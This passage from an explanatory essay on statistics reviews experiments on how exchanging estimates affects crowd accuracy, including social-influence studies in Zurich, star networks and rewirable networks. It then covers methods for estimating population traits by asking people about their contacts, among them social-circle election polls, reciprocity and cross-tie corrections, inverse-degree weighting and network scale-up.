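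Independence may be the theorem's least realistic assumption, since people who read the same newspaper tend to make the same mistakes. Negative weights can help in such cases. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects* gives an example in which two people's errors have variances of 2 and 60 and a covariance of 10. The second person tends to make the first person's error about five times as large, so comparing the two guesses shows which way the first is likely to be wrong. The best weights are 1.19 and −0.19, which give a variance of 0.48, compared with 20.5 for the plain average. Without negative weights, it is best to ignore the second person, which gives a variance of 2.

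If all guesses have the same variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation, then

effective crowd size = 1 / [correlation + (1 − correlation) × Σs²]

A correlation of 0.1 limits the effective crowd size to 10, however many people take part and however evenly they share influence. For the network of 1,000, it reduces the effective size from 114 to 9.3. Giving everyone equal influence would raise it only to 9.9.

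## Experiments in which groups exchange numerical estimates

If everyone has the same number of contacts and gives the same weight to their own figure, repeated averaging should bring people's estimates closer together without changing their mean. Experimenters have tested this by letting people see others' estimates and revise their own. Most of the questions are about facts external to the group, such as the number of sweets in a jar.

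### Students in Zurich

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12, six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned more for answers closer to the truth. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the mean of the group's previous answers, and on two they saw everyone's answers from all earlier rounds.

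When students in groups of 12 saw other people's answers, the spread of their estimates shrank sharply, but the error of the group's average barely changed. The students also became more confident, and the truth lay closer to the edge of the group's range. Ideally, six of the 12 estimates fall on each side of the truth. In groups that saw other answers, the side with fewer estimates had about one fewer than in groups that saw none. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of the crowd.

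That conclusion needs qualifying, because individuals must have improved if their guesses moved closer together around an equally good average. For any set of guesses,

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of the guesses

Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 80, 100, 120 and 140. Their mean is 110, so its squared error is 100. The guesses have a variance of 500 and an average squared error of 600. If all four people settle on 110, the mean is no better, but their average squared error falls from 600 to 100.

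The psychologist Simon Farrell found this kind of individual improvement in the Zurich data. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted the finding but argued that the group had still become less useful to an outsider. Someone who consults several experts may assume that the truth lies within the range of their answers, without knowing that the experts have influenced one another. The Zurich experiment supports this warning about relying on agreement, but it doesn't show that exchanging estimates made the groups' averages worse.

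Measuring a group's average was also harder than in Galton's contest, because a few students guessed far too high. For the murders question, the true number was 198, but the arithmetic mean of the first guesses was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which was 174. It averages the logarithms of the guesses, so very large guesses have less weight.

On all six questions, the geometric mean of the first guesses was too low and the arithmetic mean was too high. Showing students the arithmetic mean therefore pulled low guesses upward, which at first brought the geometric mean closer to the true value. But if everyone had adopted the arithmetic mean, they would usually have overshot. On every question, the arithmetic mean of the pooled first guesses had a larger percentage error than the geometric mean.

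### Equal networks and stars

Everyone in a Zurich group had access to the same information, so the experiment could not test the effect of unequal positions in a network. *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) compared two kinds of network with 40 people each. In one, everyone had four contacts. In the other, a star, one randomly chosen person had 39 contacts and everyone else saw only that person.

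Participants first answered each question alone, then twice saw the mean of their contacts' answers and could revise their own. They estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. The 1,360 participants were divided into 13 networks of each kind and eight control groups whose members could revise their answers but saw nobody else's.

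Becker (2018), in a dissertation with the same title, reports these changes between the first and third answers:

| | Four contacts each | Star | No contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (standard deviation) | −43% | −42% | −3% |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | no reliable change | no reliable change |

The averaging model explains the fall in spread well. If people give their own figure three quarters of the weight at each revision and their contacts' figures the rest, the spread should fall by about 41% in the equal network and 44% in the star. With these weights, the central person's first guess has 38% of the weight in the star's final average, compared with 2.5% for each person's first guess in the equal network.

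The group's average in a star network should therefore move more than a third of the way toward the central person's first guess. The actual averages did move in that direction, and the change in the average correlated at 0.92 with the distance between the central person's guess and the group's first average.

The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's guess pulled the group toward the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Any influential person would produce this split, so it doesn't show that the central people were especially good or bad at guessing. Becker and colleagues chose them at random, which explains why the star network had no reliable effect on accuracy overall. If popular people shared a bias, as they may outside the laboratory, the errors would not cancel across groups.

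### Accurate people revise less

The averaging model with equal weights predicts that the mean will stay the same while the median moves toward it. It therefore does not explain why the mean improved in the equal network, where Becker and colleagues found that the average error of the mean fell in 12 of the 13 groups, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers. The improvement was modest, but the control groups showed nothing similar.

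Becker attributes the result to a link between accuracy and stubbornness. Across both kinds of network, people whose first answers were further from the truth tended to change them more, with a correlation of 0.41. Part of this is expected because inaccurate people tend to be further from their contacts' average and so have further to move. When Becker held that distance constant, the correlation was still 0.25.

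In the averaging model, people who give more weight to their own latest figure have more influence. If everyone has the same number of contacts, the group settles on a weighted mean of the first guesses, with each person's guess counted in proportion to 1/(1 − w), where w is the weight that person gives their own latest figure.

Suppose the true value is 100. Half of a large group guess 110 and give their own figure 80% of the weight, while the other half guess 150 and give theirs 60%. Each person in the first half then has twice as much influence as each person in the second, because they give others only 20% of the weight instead of 40%. If the two halves are spread evenly through the network, the group will settle on 123.3 instead of the plain mean of 130.

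The mean improves in this example because both halves guess too high. If errors are evenly balanced around the truth, the mean is already right, and giving accurate people more influence can't bring it closer. This mechanism corrects some of a crowd's shared bias, which adding more people cannot do.

The evidence for the mechanism is fairly good. In the equal networks, the mean improved more on tasks where accuracy and stubbornness were more closely linked. Over 59 group estimates, the strength of this link correlated at −0.71 with the change in the mean's error. In the star networks, the correlation was −0.16 and not significant, as expected if the central person's position mattered more than anyone's stubbornness. Becker also notes that Madirolas and de Polavieja had found the link between accuracy and stubbornness in the Zurich data.

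But the link may not hold for every kind of question. Becker cites evidence that on questions with two possible answers, confident people are more often right only when the majority is right. When the majority is wrong, stubborn people could make the group's error worse. People may also be confident about the share of smokers in their country because all their friends agree, even if those friends are unrepresentative.

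### Networks that people can rewire

Accurate people could gain even more influence if others chose to listen to them. Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 719 and 702 participants, in groups of 12 (*Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, 2020). In each of 20 rounds, participants estimated the correlation in a scatter plot, or how closely its points followed a line. Everyone in a group saw plots with the same true correlation, but some plots were harder to read. After ten rounds, the difficulty of each person's plots changed, so the group's best-informed members could become its worst-informed.

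In the first experiment, some participants worked alone, some saw the answers of the same three people in every round, and some could choose up to three people to follow. All of them learned the correct answer after each round. The second experiment varied the feedback for people who could choose whom to follow. Some learned nothing about accuracy, some learned only how accurate their own answers were, and some learned how accurate everyone's answers were.

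When people received feedback and could change their contacts, groups produced average estimates that were more accurate than those of their best member. Almaatouq and colleagues attribute this to people connecting to those who had done well, and to accurate people resisting influence more. Accurate people therefore tended to have both more connections and more stable opinions, so an unequal network could be an advantage, unlike in the star networks, where positions were assigned at random.

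Choosing contacts for their accuracy depends on learning quickly who was right. People who estimate the national share of smokers seldom get such feedback, and may instead choose contacts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The experiment also repeated one kind of task, so past success was a useful guide to future success.

### Averaging or joining a cluster

All these explanations assume that people average what they see. According to a survey quoted in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026), in several experiments averaging described people's behaviour better than ideal Bayesian reasoning did. A third possibility is that people look for a group of similar answers and choose one of them. If three contacts say 1 and a fourth says 0, an observer might decide that the fourth misunderstood the question, and so give 1 as their own answer instead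 of the average, 0.75.

Denton and colleagues compared these two rules using the data from the scatter-plot experiments. They fitted each model to the odd-numbered rounds and tested it on 9,971 revisions from the even-numbered ones. Two examples show how differently people can respond:

| Own first guess | Guesses of three others | Prediction from averaging | Actual revised guess |
|---|---|---|---|
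| 0.63 | 0.14, 0.30, 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.14 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The averaging model's predictions give a person's own guess twice the weight of each other guess. The first person behaved almost exactly as predicted. The second person moved away from the average and ended up between their own guess and the closest other guess.

On the main measure of fit, the cluster model beat averaging in all five conditions in which people saw others' answers, both with and without the people who had not changed their guess. On another measure, based on the median fit, the results were mixed unless Denton and colleagues excluded people who generally revised very little.

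The comparison may understate how much averaging people do. Each fitted model gives everyone in a condition the same self-weight, although the earlier experiments suggest that accurate people are more stubborn. If some people average and others barely change their estimates, many answers will be close to people's own first guesses, and the cluster model can fit such answers more easily. A stronger test would let the self-weight vary between people in both models.

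If people join clusters of opinion instead of averaging the answers they see, giving everyone the same number of contacts no longer guarantees that the group's mean will stay the same, because people may ignore some of those answers. In simulations by Denton and colleagues, 100 people started with opinions between 0 and 1 while the truth was 0.9, and they could drop inaccurate contacts and add accurate ones. Groups whose members joined clusters ended up further from the truth than groups whose members averaged, and their opinions remained more divided.

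### Skewed first guesses

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization, the concentration of influence in a few people, the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. But its effect also depends on the shape of the first guesses, as *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues. The work models a group's final estimate as

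final estimate = ω × one random person's guess + (1 − ω) × mean of all guesses

where ω runs from 0, for equal influence, to 1, for a group that copies one person.

Suppose the truth is 100, and in a group of ten people, nine guess 100 and one guesses 2,000. The mean is 290. If ω is 1/3 and the influential person is one of the nine, the group's estimate is 227, which is closer to the truth than the mean. If the influential person is the one who guessed 2,000, the estimate is 860. Centralization therefore helps nine times out of ten when the influential person is chosen at random.

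Centralization can improve a group's estimate more often than not without reducing its average error. In this example, the average error is 190 with or without the influential person, because the one large miss offsets the nine improvements. If large errors are especially harmful, equal influence is better. The theoretical analysis measures only how often centralization produces the more accurate estimate, and according to the same work, another measure of performance could change the result.

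The same work reanalyses four experiments with 2,885 participants and 687 group estimates, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues. For each task, it calculates whether a symmetric bell curve or a distribution with a long tail of high guesses better fits the first guesses. The long-tailed distribution fitted better for most tasks, and in those tasks groups with more centralized influence had smaller errors. Such groups had larger errors when the bell curve fitted better.

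The reanalysis is good evidence that the task matters, but weaker evidence that centralization is the cause. It treats a group's average before any exchange as fully decentralized and assumes that exchange can only make influence more unequal. The greater improvement it finds on skewed tasks could therefore also occur because people with extreme guesses are more willing to revise them.

Skew also affects which average improves. Becker and colleagues included percentage questions because questions about counts tend to produce skewed guesses. In 21 of 24 group estimates of counts, the mean of the first guesses was on the same side of the median as the truth, so a median that moved toward the mean would at first become more accurate. This was true of only 18 of 35 estimates of percentages. The median can therefore improve because of the questions chosen, even if nobody has learned who is accurate.

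### When individuals improve but the group does not

Exchanging estimates reduces their spread and improves individual accuracy more consistently than it affects the group's average. For example, *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment in which groups of six estimated proportions three times. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale of 100, so nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange.

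*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) combines data from six papers, including the Zurich and star experiments, an experiment on partisan crowds, and two experiments in which people talked through a text chat. In each trial, one group answered one question. The spread of estimates fell in 90% of the 2,236 trials and rose in 9%.

Exchanging estimates can reduce individuals' errors on average even when it makes the group's mean worse. If the true value is 100 and the four people who guessed 80, 100, 120 and 140 all settle on 120, the error of their mean doubles from 10 to 20, but their average squared error falls from 600 to 400. Only the person who guessed 140 becomes more accurate, while the person who guessed 100 is now wrong by 20.

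Pilgrim and Becker report that their data closely fit the equation linking these changes. But the equation follows from the definition of variance, so it would hold for any numbers, and the fit is not evidence about how people behave. How often individuals improved is more informative. In equal networks where people exchanged numbers, and in free discussion, people who changed their answer were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in trials where the group's mean got worse. In star networks where the mean got worse, people who changed their answer were about as likely to get worse as to improve.

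Exchanging estimates helped good guessers as well as poor ones. Pilgrim and Becker ranked people by their accuracy on the other questions, because a good first answer to the same question can be lucky and leaves little room to improve. Even the most accurate quarter were more likely to improve than to get worse after an exchange.

To explain when the group's mean improves, Pilgrim and Becker use the same formula as for the gap in the degree-weighted mean, with influence in place of degree. Whether the mean rises or falls therefore depends on the correlation between influence and first guesses. They attribute this correlation to two tendencies, calibration (accurate people have more influence) and herding (people close to the group's average have more influence). In a biased group, calibration moves the mean toward the truth, while herding keeps it near the original error or makes the error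 larger. Too much calibration can also reduce accuracy, because even the most accurate member may be less accurate than the group's mean, and a group that follows that person can overshoot the truth.

Pilgrim and Becker could not measure either tendency, because the experiments don't show how much each person influenced the others. In the equal networks, for instance, differences in influence come only from how stubborn people are, which is hard to estimate from one or two revisions. Researchers could measure stubbornness on one set of questions and use it to predict how the group's mean would change on another.

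## Recovering the true value from what people report about their contacts

A pollster can estimate the share of smokers by asking people whether they smoke. If the sample is representative and the answers are honest, the estimate is unbiased. Asking people about their contacts may add a perception gap, but it can still give a better estimate because each answer describes many people.

### Less variance, more bias

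Suppose a pollster questions n people chosen at random. Let f be the true share with the trait, g the gap in the average local perception, and V the variance of local perceptions from person to person. The mean squared error, which is again the squared bias plus the variance, is then

- f(1 − f)/n if people report their own trait
- g² + V/n if people report the share among their contacts

Asking about contacts is therefore more accurate only if

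n < [f(1 − f) − V] / g²

If everyone had ten contacts drawn independently from the population, V would be a tenth of f(1 − f), and asking one respondent about their contacts would be as informative as asking ten people about themselves. Homophily makes V larger. In a completely segregated population, every local perception is 0 or 1, so V equals f(1 − f) and asking respondents about their contacts is no more informative than asking about their own opinions.

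In the 700/300 example, V is 0.027, compared with 0.21 for people's own answers, and the gap is 3.8 percentage points, so asking about contacts is more accurate for samples of up to 126 people. The next table gives the typical errors (root mean squared) for a much larger population with the same proportions and numbers of contacts.

| Respondents | Error when people report their own group | Error when people report on their contacts |
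|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 3.8 points |

### Choosing respondents with many contacts

A pollster can reduce the variance further by questioning people who have many contacts. Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *What Do Your Friends Think?*, propose ways to find such people without a map of the network, an approach they call neighborhood expectation polling. The pollster asks respondents what share of the population has a trait, assuming that they will answer with the share among their contacts. In the Dutch survey described earlier, reports about contacts were closer to the truth than estimates of the population, so asking about contacts directly may work better.

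One method questions a random contact of each randomly chosen person. Another follows a long random walk from contact to contact and questions the person at the end. The walk reaches people in proportion to their degree, so the expected value of their answers is the degree-weighted mean, for the same reason that repeated averaging leaves that mean unchanged. Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy prove that the walk is at least as accurate as asking people about themselves if

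n ≤ [Var(x) − λ² × degree-weighted mean] × (mean degree)² / Cov(k, x)²

Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when only a few ties connect large parts of the network. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it uses an upper bound on the variance.

Well-connected respondents don't always help. In the 700/300 example, the walk has a gap of 5.9 points instead of 3.8, so it stops being better than asking people about themselves once the sample exceeds 51 people.

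Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy simulated polls on five real networks of 4,039 to 14,113 members. They assigned a trait to some members so that its correlation with degree was −0.1, 0 or 0.1. Both friend-based methods were more accurate than asking people about themselves when there were fewer than about 50 respondents, and at every sample size tested when the correlation was zero. When the correlation was −0.1 or 0.1, questioning a random contact gave the smallest errors, because it reaches fairly popular people with less bias than the long walk.

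These tests favour asking about contacts because the samples were small, at most about 1% of each network or roughly 140 people, and because the assigned traits depended only on degree, so there was little homophily to increase V. However, data on real behaviour also provide some support for the method. Lee and Jo describe simulated polls by Alipourfard and colleagues among 5,409 Twitter users, in which polling through contacts had a smaller error for most of the 500 hashtags tested.

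### Social-circle questions in elections

Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, tested the idea on real voters. They asked people how they would vote, what percentage of their social contacts were likely to vote, and what percentage of those likely voters would choose each candidate. Contacts were adults the respondent had communicated with in the past month. The questions ran in two American polls in 2016, by GfK and the University of Southern California (USC), and in a French poll by BVA in 2017.

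| Poll | Average error per candidate: own vote | Average error per candidate: contacts | Error in the lead: own vote | Error in the lead: contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GfK, United States | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| USC, United States | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| BVA, France, first round | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| BVA, France, second round | 4.2 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 3.9 |

In both American polls, the social-circle question was better at predicting the overall distribution of votes but worse at predicting the lead of one main candidate over the other. Most of the improvement came from the minor candidates. In the GfK poll, people's own intentions gave these candidates 10.6% of the vote and the social-circle answers gave them 6.1%. They actually received 5.7%. In France, the social-circle question did better on both measures, although an average of other polls had an even smaller error per candidate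 in the first round, at 0.8 points.

The answers about contacts did have less sampling error. For Clinton's share in the GfK poll, the standard error was 0.78 points, compared with 1.22 for people's own intentions. Getting the same precision from people's own intentions would have taken about 2.4 times as many respondents. That multiple is far smaller than the number of contacts each person has, as one would expect if friends tend to vote alike.

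Asking about contacts should help most in small samples, and the American polls had only about 27 and 44 respondents per state. The social-circle question predicted the winner in 82% of the 11 swing states in the GfK poll and 73% in the USC poll, compared with 46% and 64% for people's own intentions. But the USC answers about contacts also put Trump 3.9 points ahead in the national vote, which he lost by 2.1. Some of the correct predictions in close states may therefore have come from overestimating his support.

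Asking people about their contacts can improve predictions even in elections with many parties. *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* (Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the Dutch election of 2017, the average error per party was 1.26 percentage points when respondents reported on their contacts and 1.45 when they reported their own intentions. In Sweden in 2018, the errors were 1.41 and 2.20. The largest error was for the Dutch Labour Party, which won 5.7% of the vote. Respondents' own intentions gave it 10.2%, and their reports about contacts gave it 14.0%. The party had just lost most of its support, and people may have been remembering how their friends used to vote.

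Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found no significant advantage for the populist parties in either country. This counts against the idea that the question works mainly because people report their friends' embarrassing choices more readily than their own, though voters may not have found these parties embarrassing.

*Combining survey questions with a Bayesian bootstrap method yields accurate election forecasts* (Olsson, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes later American forecasts that combined people's own voting intentions, their reports about contacts and their expectations about the winner. Prelec (2022), a member of the team, reports that the forecast gave about 10% of the weight to own intentions, 65% to reports about contacts and 25% to expectations, and that it was more accurate than own intentions alone in 2018 and 2020. According to Key, in *Can these questions continue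 to make political polls more accurate?*, own intentions in the 2020 USC poll gave Biden a lead of 10 points, while the team's forecast was within a point of his actual lead of 4.5. But the team also wrongly predicted a narrow Electoral College victory for Trump, based on limited data from each state.

Results were less encouraging in 2024, when YouGov asked likely voters in Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin how their neighbourhood would vote. The answers correctly predicted that Trump would win all four states, while people's own intentions predicted the right winner in only two. But the neighbourhood answers greatly overstated Trump's support. In every state, the actual result fell outside their 95% interval but inside the interval for own intentions. Own intentions were also a strong benchmark that year, since AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025),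 a review by the American association of pollsters, found that published polls had been largely accurate.

The friendship paradox can't explain this error. Each voter lives in one neighbourhood, and a representative sample includes people from each neighbourhood in proportion to its number of voters, so accurate reports would average to the state result. YouGov compared the answers with the results in people's ZIP codes and found that supporters of both candidates generally overstated their own candidate's local support, with larger errors among Trump supporters. ZIP codes may not match what people think of as their neighbourhood, but the comparison suggests that most of the error came from inaccurate reports.

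### An estimator that uses cross ties

A poll that asks people about both their own vote and their contacts' votes also shows how divided the network is. In their 2025 study, Palermo and colleagues used this information to correct the answers about contacts.

The first simulations used electorates of 100,000 people with an average of 50 contacts each, where one side had between 45% and 55% of the vote. The share of ties that ran between the sides, q, varied from 10% to 50%. Each simulated poll had 1,000 respondents. In most settings, the plain social-circle question had a smaller mean squared error than the question about people's own intentions. Its advantage shrank when few ties ran between the sides. It did worse when q was above 40% and one side was well ahead, because the bias was larger.

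To estimate q, let q₁ and q₂ be the average shares of contacts on the other side, as reported by each side's supporters. If X ties run between the sides and the sides have total degrees D₁ and D₂, then q₁ is X/D₁ and q₂ is X/D₂. The total number of ties is (D₁ + D₂)/2, so

q = 2X / (D₁ + D₂) = 2 / (1/q₁ + 1/q₂)

In the 700/300 example, shares of 3/13 and 7/17 give the correct q, 0.296. In real data, the average of people's individual shares equals X/D₁ or X/D₂ only if those shares are unrelated to degree within each side.

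Now let p be the share of respondents who support a candidate and s the average support they report among their contacts. Supporters report a share of 1 − q₁ and the others report q₂, so

s = p(1 − q₁) + (1 − p)q₂

Palermo and colleagues assume that both sides have the same average number of in-group contacts. Then q₁ is q/[1 + (1 − q)(2f − 1)], as in their formula given earlier, and q₂ is the same with a minus sign after the 1. In a close election, (1 − q)(2f − 1) is small, and leaving out its square gives

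s − ½ = (1 − 2q)(p − ½) + 2q(1 − q)(f − ½)

The first term depends on who happened to be in the sample, and the second on the whole electorate. Solving for f gives the adjusted estimate:

f = ½ + [(s − ½) − (1 − 2q)(p − ½)] / [2q(1 − q)]

The adjusted estimate is 69.3% in the 700/300 example, where the true share is 70%. In the simulations, it was more accurate than one based on people's own intentions in every setting tested.

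Palermo and colleagues then applied it to the 2016 GfK and USC polls, leaving out supporters of minor candidates. The table shows Trump's estimated share of the vote for the two main candidates, with the original scores from −1 to +1 in brackets. His actual share was 48.9% (−0.022).

| Estimate | GfK | USC |
|---|---|---|
| Own intentions | 46.1% (−0.079) | 52.1% (0.042) |
| Contacts | 45.6% (−0.089) | 52.0% (0.040) |
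| Adjusted | 43.4% (−0.132) | 52.5% (0.050) |

The adjusted estimate was much worse than the others in the GfK poll and slightly worse in the USC poll. Palermo and colleagues caution that two polls can't prove or disprove their framework, and suggest that inaccurate reports or unequal numbers of in-group contacts may explain the poor results.

In the GfK data, respondents' own voting intentions put Trump 2.9 points too low. If this was due to chance in choosing respondents, their contacts should have been more typical of the electorate, and the answers about contacts should have been only about 1.4 points too low, but they were 3.4 points too low. The formula divides the unexplained 2 points by 2q(1 − q), which is 0.36, so the error grows to 5.5 points. Both the respondents and their friends may have been unusually favourable to Clinton, or respondents may have assumed that their friends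 agreed with them.

Palermo and colleagues also report that the social-circle question had a smaller mean squared error than the question about people's own intentions in both polls. But they calculated this error around each poll's own estimate, so it measures only sampling variation. The social-circle question was closer to the election result than the own-intentions question in the USC poll, but further from it in the GfK poll.

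### A correction from reciprocity

Another correction, derived here rather than taken from a published study, relies on the fact that a mutual tie between two groups must appear in both groups' reports. It doesn't need equal numbers of in-group contacts.

Let the groups' shares of n people be f and 1 − f, their mean degrees d₁ and d₂, and their shares of contacts in the other group q₁ and q₂. The first group has nfd₁q₁ ties to the second, and the second has n(1 − f)d₂q₂ ties to the first. These are the same ties, so

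f / (1 − f) = d₂q₂ / (d₁q₁)

f = d₂q₂ / (d₁q₁ + d₂q₂)

In the 700/300 example, the mean degrees are 13 and 17, and the shares are 3/13 and 7/17. Multiplying each mean degree by its share gives 3 and 7, so f is 7/(3 + 7), or exactly 70%.

If a pollster doesn't know the degrees and assumes they are equal, the formula becomes q₂/(q₁ + q₂) and gives 64.1%. This is the consensus value of repeated averaging, which Palermo and colleagues calculated from the same two shares in their 2026 study of surveys. A pollster therefore can't tell from the percentages alone whether a group is large or well connected.

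The products d₁q₁ and d₂q₂ are the average number of contacts that members of each group have on the other side. A pollster could ask for these numbers directly, without asking how many contacts people have in total. The formula doesn't use the groups' shares of the sample, so it would still work if one side's supporters were less willing to take part, provided that those who did were typical of their side in how many opponents they knew.

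The cost is sampling error. If the number of outside contacts has a standard deviation of c times its mean in both groups, and the sample contains the groups in their true proportions, the standard error is approximately

c × √[f(1 − f)/n]

This is c times the standard error from asking people about themselves. People often have very different numbers of contacts, so c may well be above 1. If it is, and the sample is representative and the answers are honest, it would be better to ask people only about themselves.

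### Weighting by one over degree

Respondent-driven sampling reaches groups such as drug injectors by having members recruit their contacts. Under suitable conditions, a person's chance of being recruited is proportional to their degree. Weighting each person by 1/k cancels this advantage:

estimated mean = Σ(x/k) / Σ(1/k)

In the six-person network, A appears four times on the list of contacts, and each appearance now counts for a quarter. Every person's total weight is 1, so the estimated share of smokers falls from 0.5 to the true 1/3.

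This works well when a computer can count each person's contacts directly. Lee and Jo describe a study by Kurant and colleagues in which a program followed links between Facebook users and reached less than 1% of the network. After correction, the estimated average number of friends was 85.4, compared with a true value of 94.1.

Weighting each contact by 1/k doesn't correct a poll in which each observer counts once, because a person's weight in that poll is κ rather than their degree. In the six-person poll, this weighting lowers the estimate from 0.625 only to 0.455. Full correction would require weights of 1/κ, which depend on how many contacts each person's contacts have, and respondents are unlikely to know this about all their friends.

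### Estimating the size of a hidden group

The network scale-up method estimates the size of a hidden group by asking ordinary people how many of its members they know. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2014) gives an example in which respondents have 100,000 contacts in total, of whom 5,000 inject drugs, so the basic estimate is that 5% of the population injects drugs. Researchers estimate respondents' total number of contacts by asking them how many people they know in groups of known size, such as doctors or widowers.

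If people report their contacts completely and accurately, the basic estimate equals the degree-weighted mean. Dividing it by the degree ratio (the hidden group's average degree divided by the whole population's) gives the true share.

Contacts may also not know, or not say, that somebody belongs to the group. Feehan and Salganik therefore use

true size = basic estimate / (frame ratio × degree ratio × true positive rate)

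The true positive rate is the share of ties to group members that respondents report. The frame ratio corrects for surveying only part of the population, such as adults. Suppose the survey covers everyone, drug injectors have 80% as many contacts as other people, and respondents report half of their ties to injectors. The basic estimate is then 40% of the true number.

Feehan and Salganik's generalized estimator avoids the separate ratios by using the same kind of accounting as the reciprocity correction. The number of reports people make about a group's members must equal the number those members receive. If a whole population would make 60,000 reports about drug injectors, and the average injector would appear in 30 of them, there are 60,000 / 30 = 2,000 injectors.

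The difficulty is finding out how many reports members of the hidden group receive. Researchers can survey some members and ask, for example, how many widowers they know and how many of those widowers know about their drug use. People in the groups they ask about must, on average, know of about as many injectors as other people do. Feehan and Salganik suggest that postal workers would be suitable but drug treatment counsellors would not, because they know far more injectors. The researchers also need a sample of the hidden group with known relative chances of selection. This usually means respondent-driven sampling, and statisticians disagree about how well that works.

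*Estimating and Correcting Degree Ratio Bias in the Network Scale-up Method* (2023) proposes a way to estimate the degree ratio without surveying the hidden group. For each group of known size, the method measures how steeply the number of group members a respondent knows rises with the respondent's degree. It then fits a line relating these slopes to the errors in the groups' estimated sizes, and uses the hidden group's slope to predict the error in its estimated size. According to the paper, the correction may only fit noise if the relationship is weak, as it often is for groups defined by first names.

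### What each method must know

| Method | Information needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Social-circle question alone | Share of contacts with the trait | The trait is unrelated to visibility weight |
| Adjusted estimate of Palermo and colleagues | Own trait and share of contacts with it | Both groups have equal numbers of in-group contacts |
| Reciprocity correction | Own trait and number of contacts in the other group | Both groups report the same proportion of the ties between them |
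| Inverse-degree weighting | Trait and degree of each person reached | The chance of reaching people is proportional to degree |
| Basic network scale-up | Number of members known, total contacts and population size | Members are as well connected as others, and their contacts know and report the trait |
| Generalized network scale-up | Number of members known and how many people know about each member | Nobody reports a contact as a member by mistake |

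People often don't know the traits of their contacts. In *Voting Friendships and Family poll results*, a YouGov poll from 2024, 11% of Americans were unsure how their immediate family would vote, 13% how their close friends would, and 26% how their neighbours would. Stigmatised traits such as drug use are probably even less visible.

When a trait is hidden, a correct formula can give a less accurate estimate than the uncorrected average. Suppose that in the 700/300 population, majority members recognise only 80% of their minority contacts and leave the rest out of their reports, while minority members recognise everyone. Majority members then report an average of 2.4 outside contacts instead of 3, and the reciprocity correction gives 7/9.4, or 74.5%. The uncorrected average rises from 66.2% to 68.8%, closer to the true 70%, because the two errors partly cancel. If both groups overlooked the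 same proportion of outside contacts, the reciprocity correction would still give 70%.

When respondents overestimate how many of their friends agree with them, q looks smaller, so the formula divides by a smaller number and magnifies other errors in the adjusted estimate more. The GfK and USC polls gave similar values of q, 0.233 and 0.245, but this doesn't show that either is accurate, because respondents in both could have made the same mistake.

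Galesic and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative sample's reports about contacts will probably give a biased average too. In the Dutch poll, support for the party Denk was about 0.3% on both questions, although the party won 2.1% of the vote. The sample probably contained too few Denk voters and too few of their friends. If the averages for respondents' own intentions and for their contacts are off by the same amount, the adjusted estimate multiplies that error by 1/(1 − q), or about 1.3 in the 2016 polls. The reciprocity correction would still work if the sample had too many Clinton voters, but not if those voters had unusually few friends who supported Trump.
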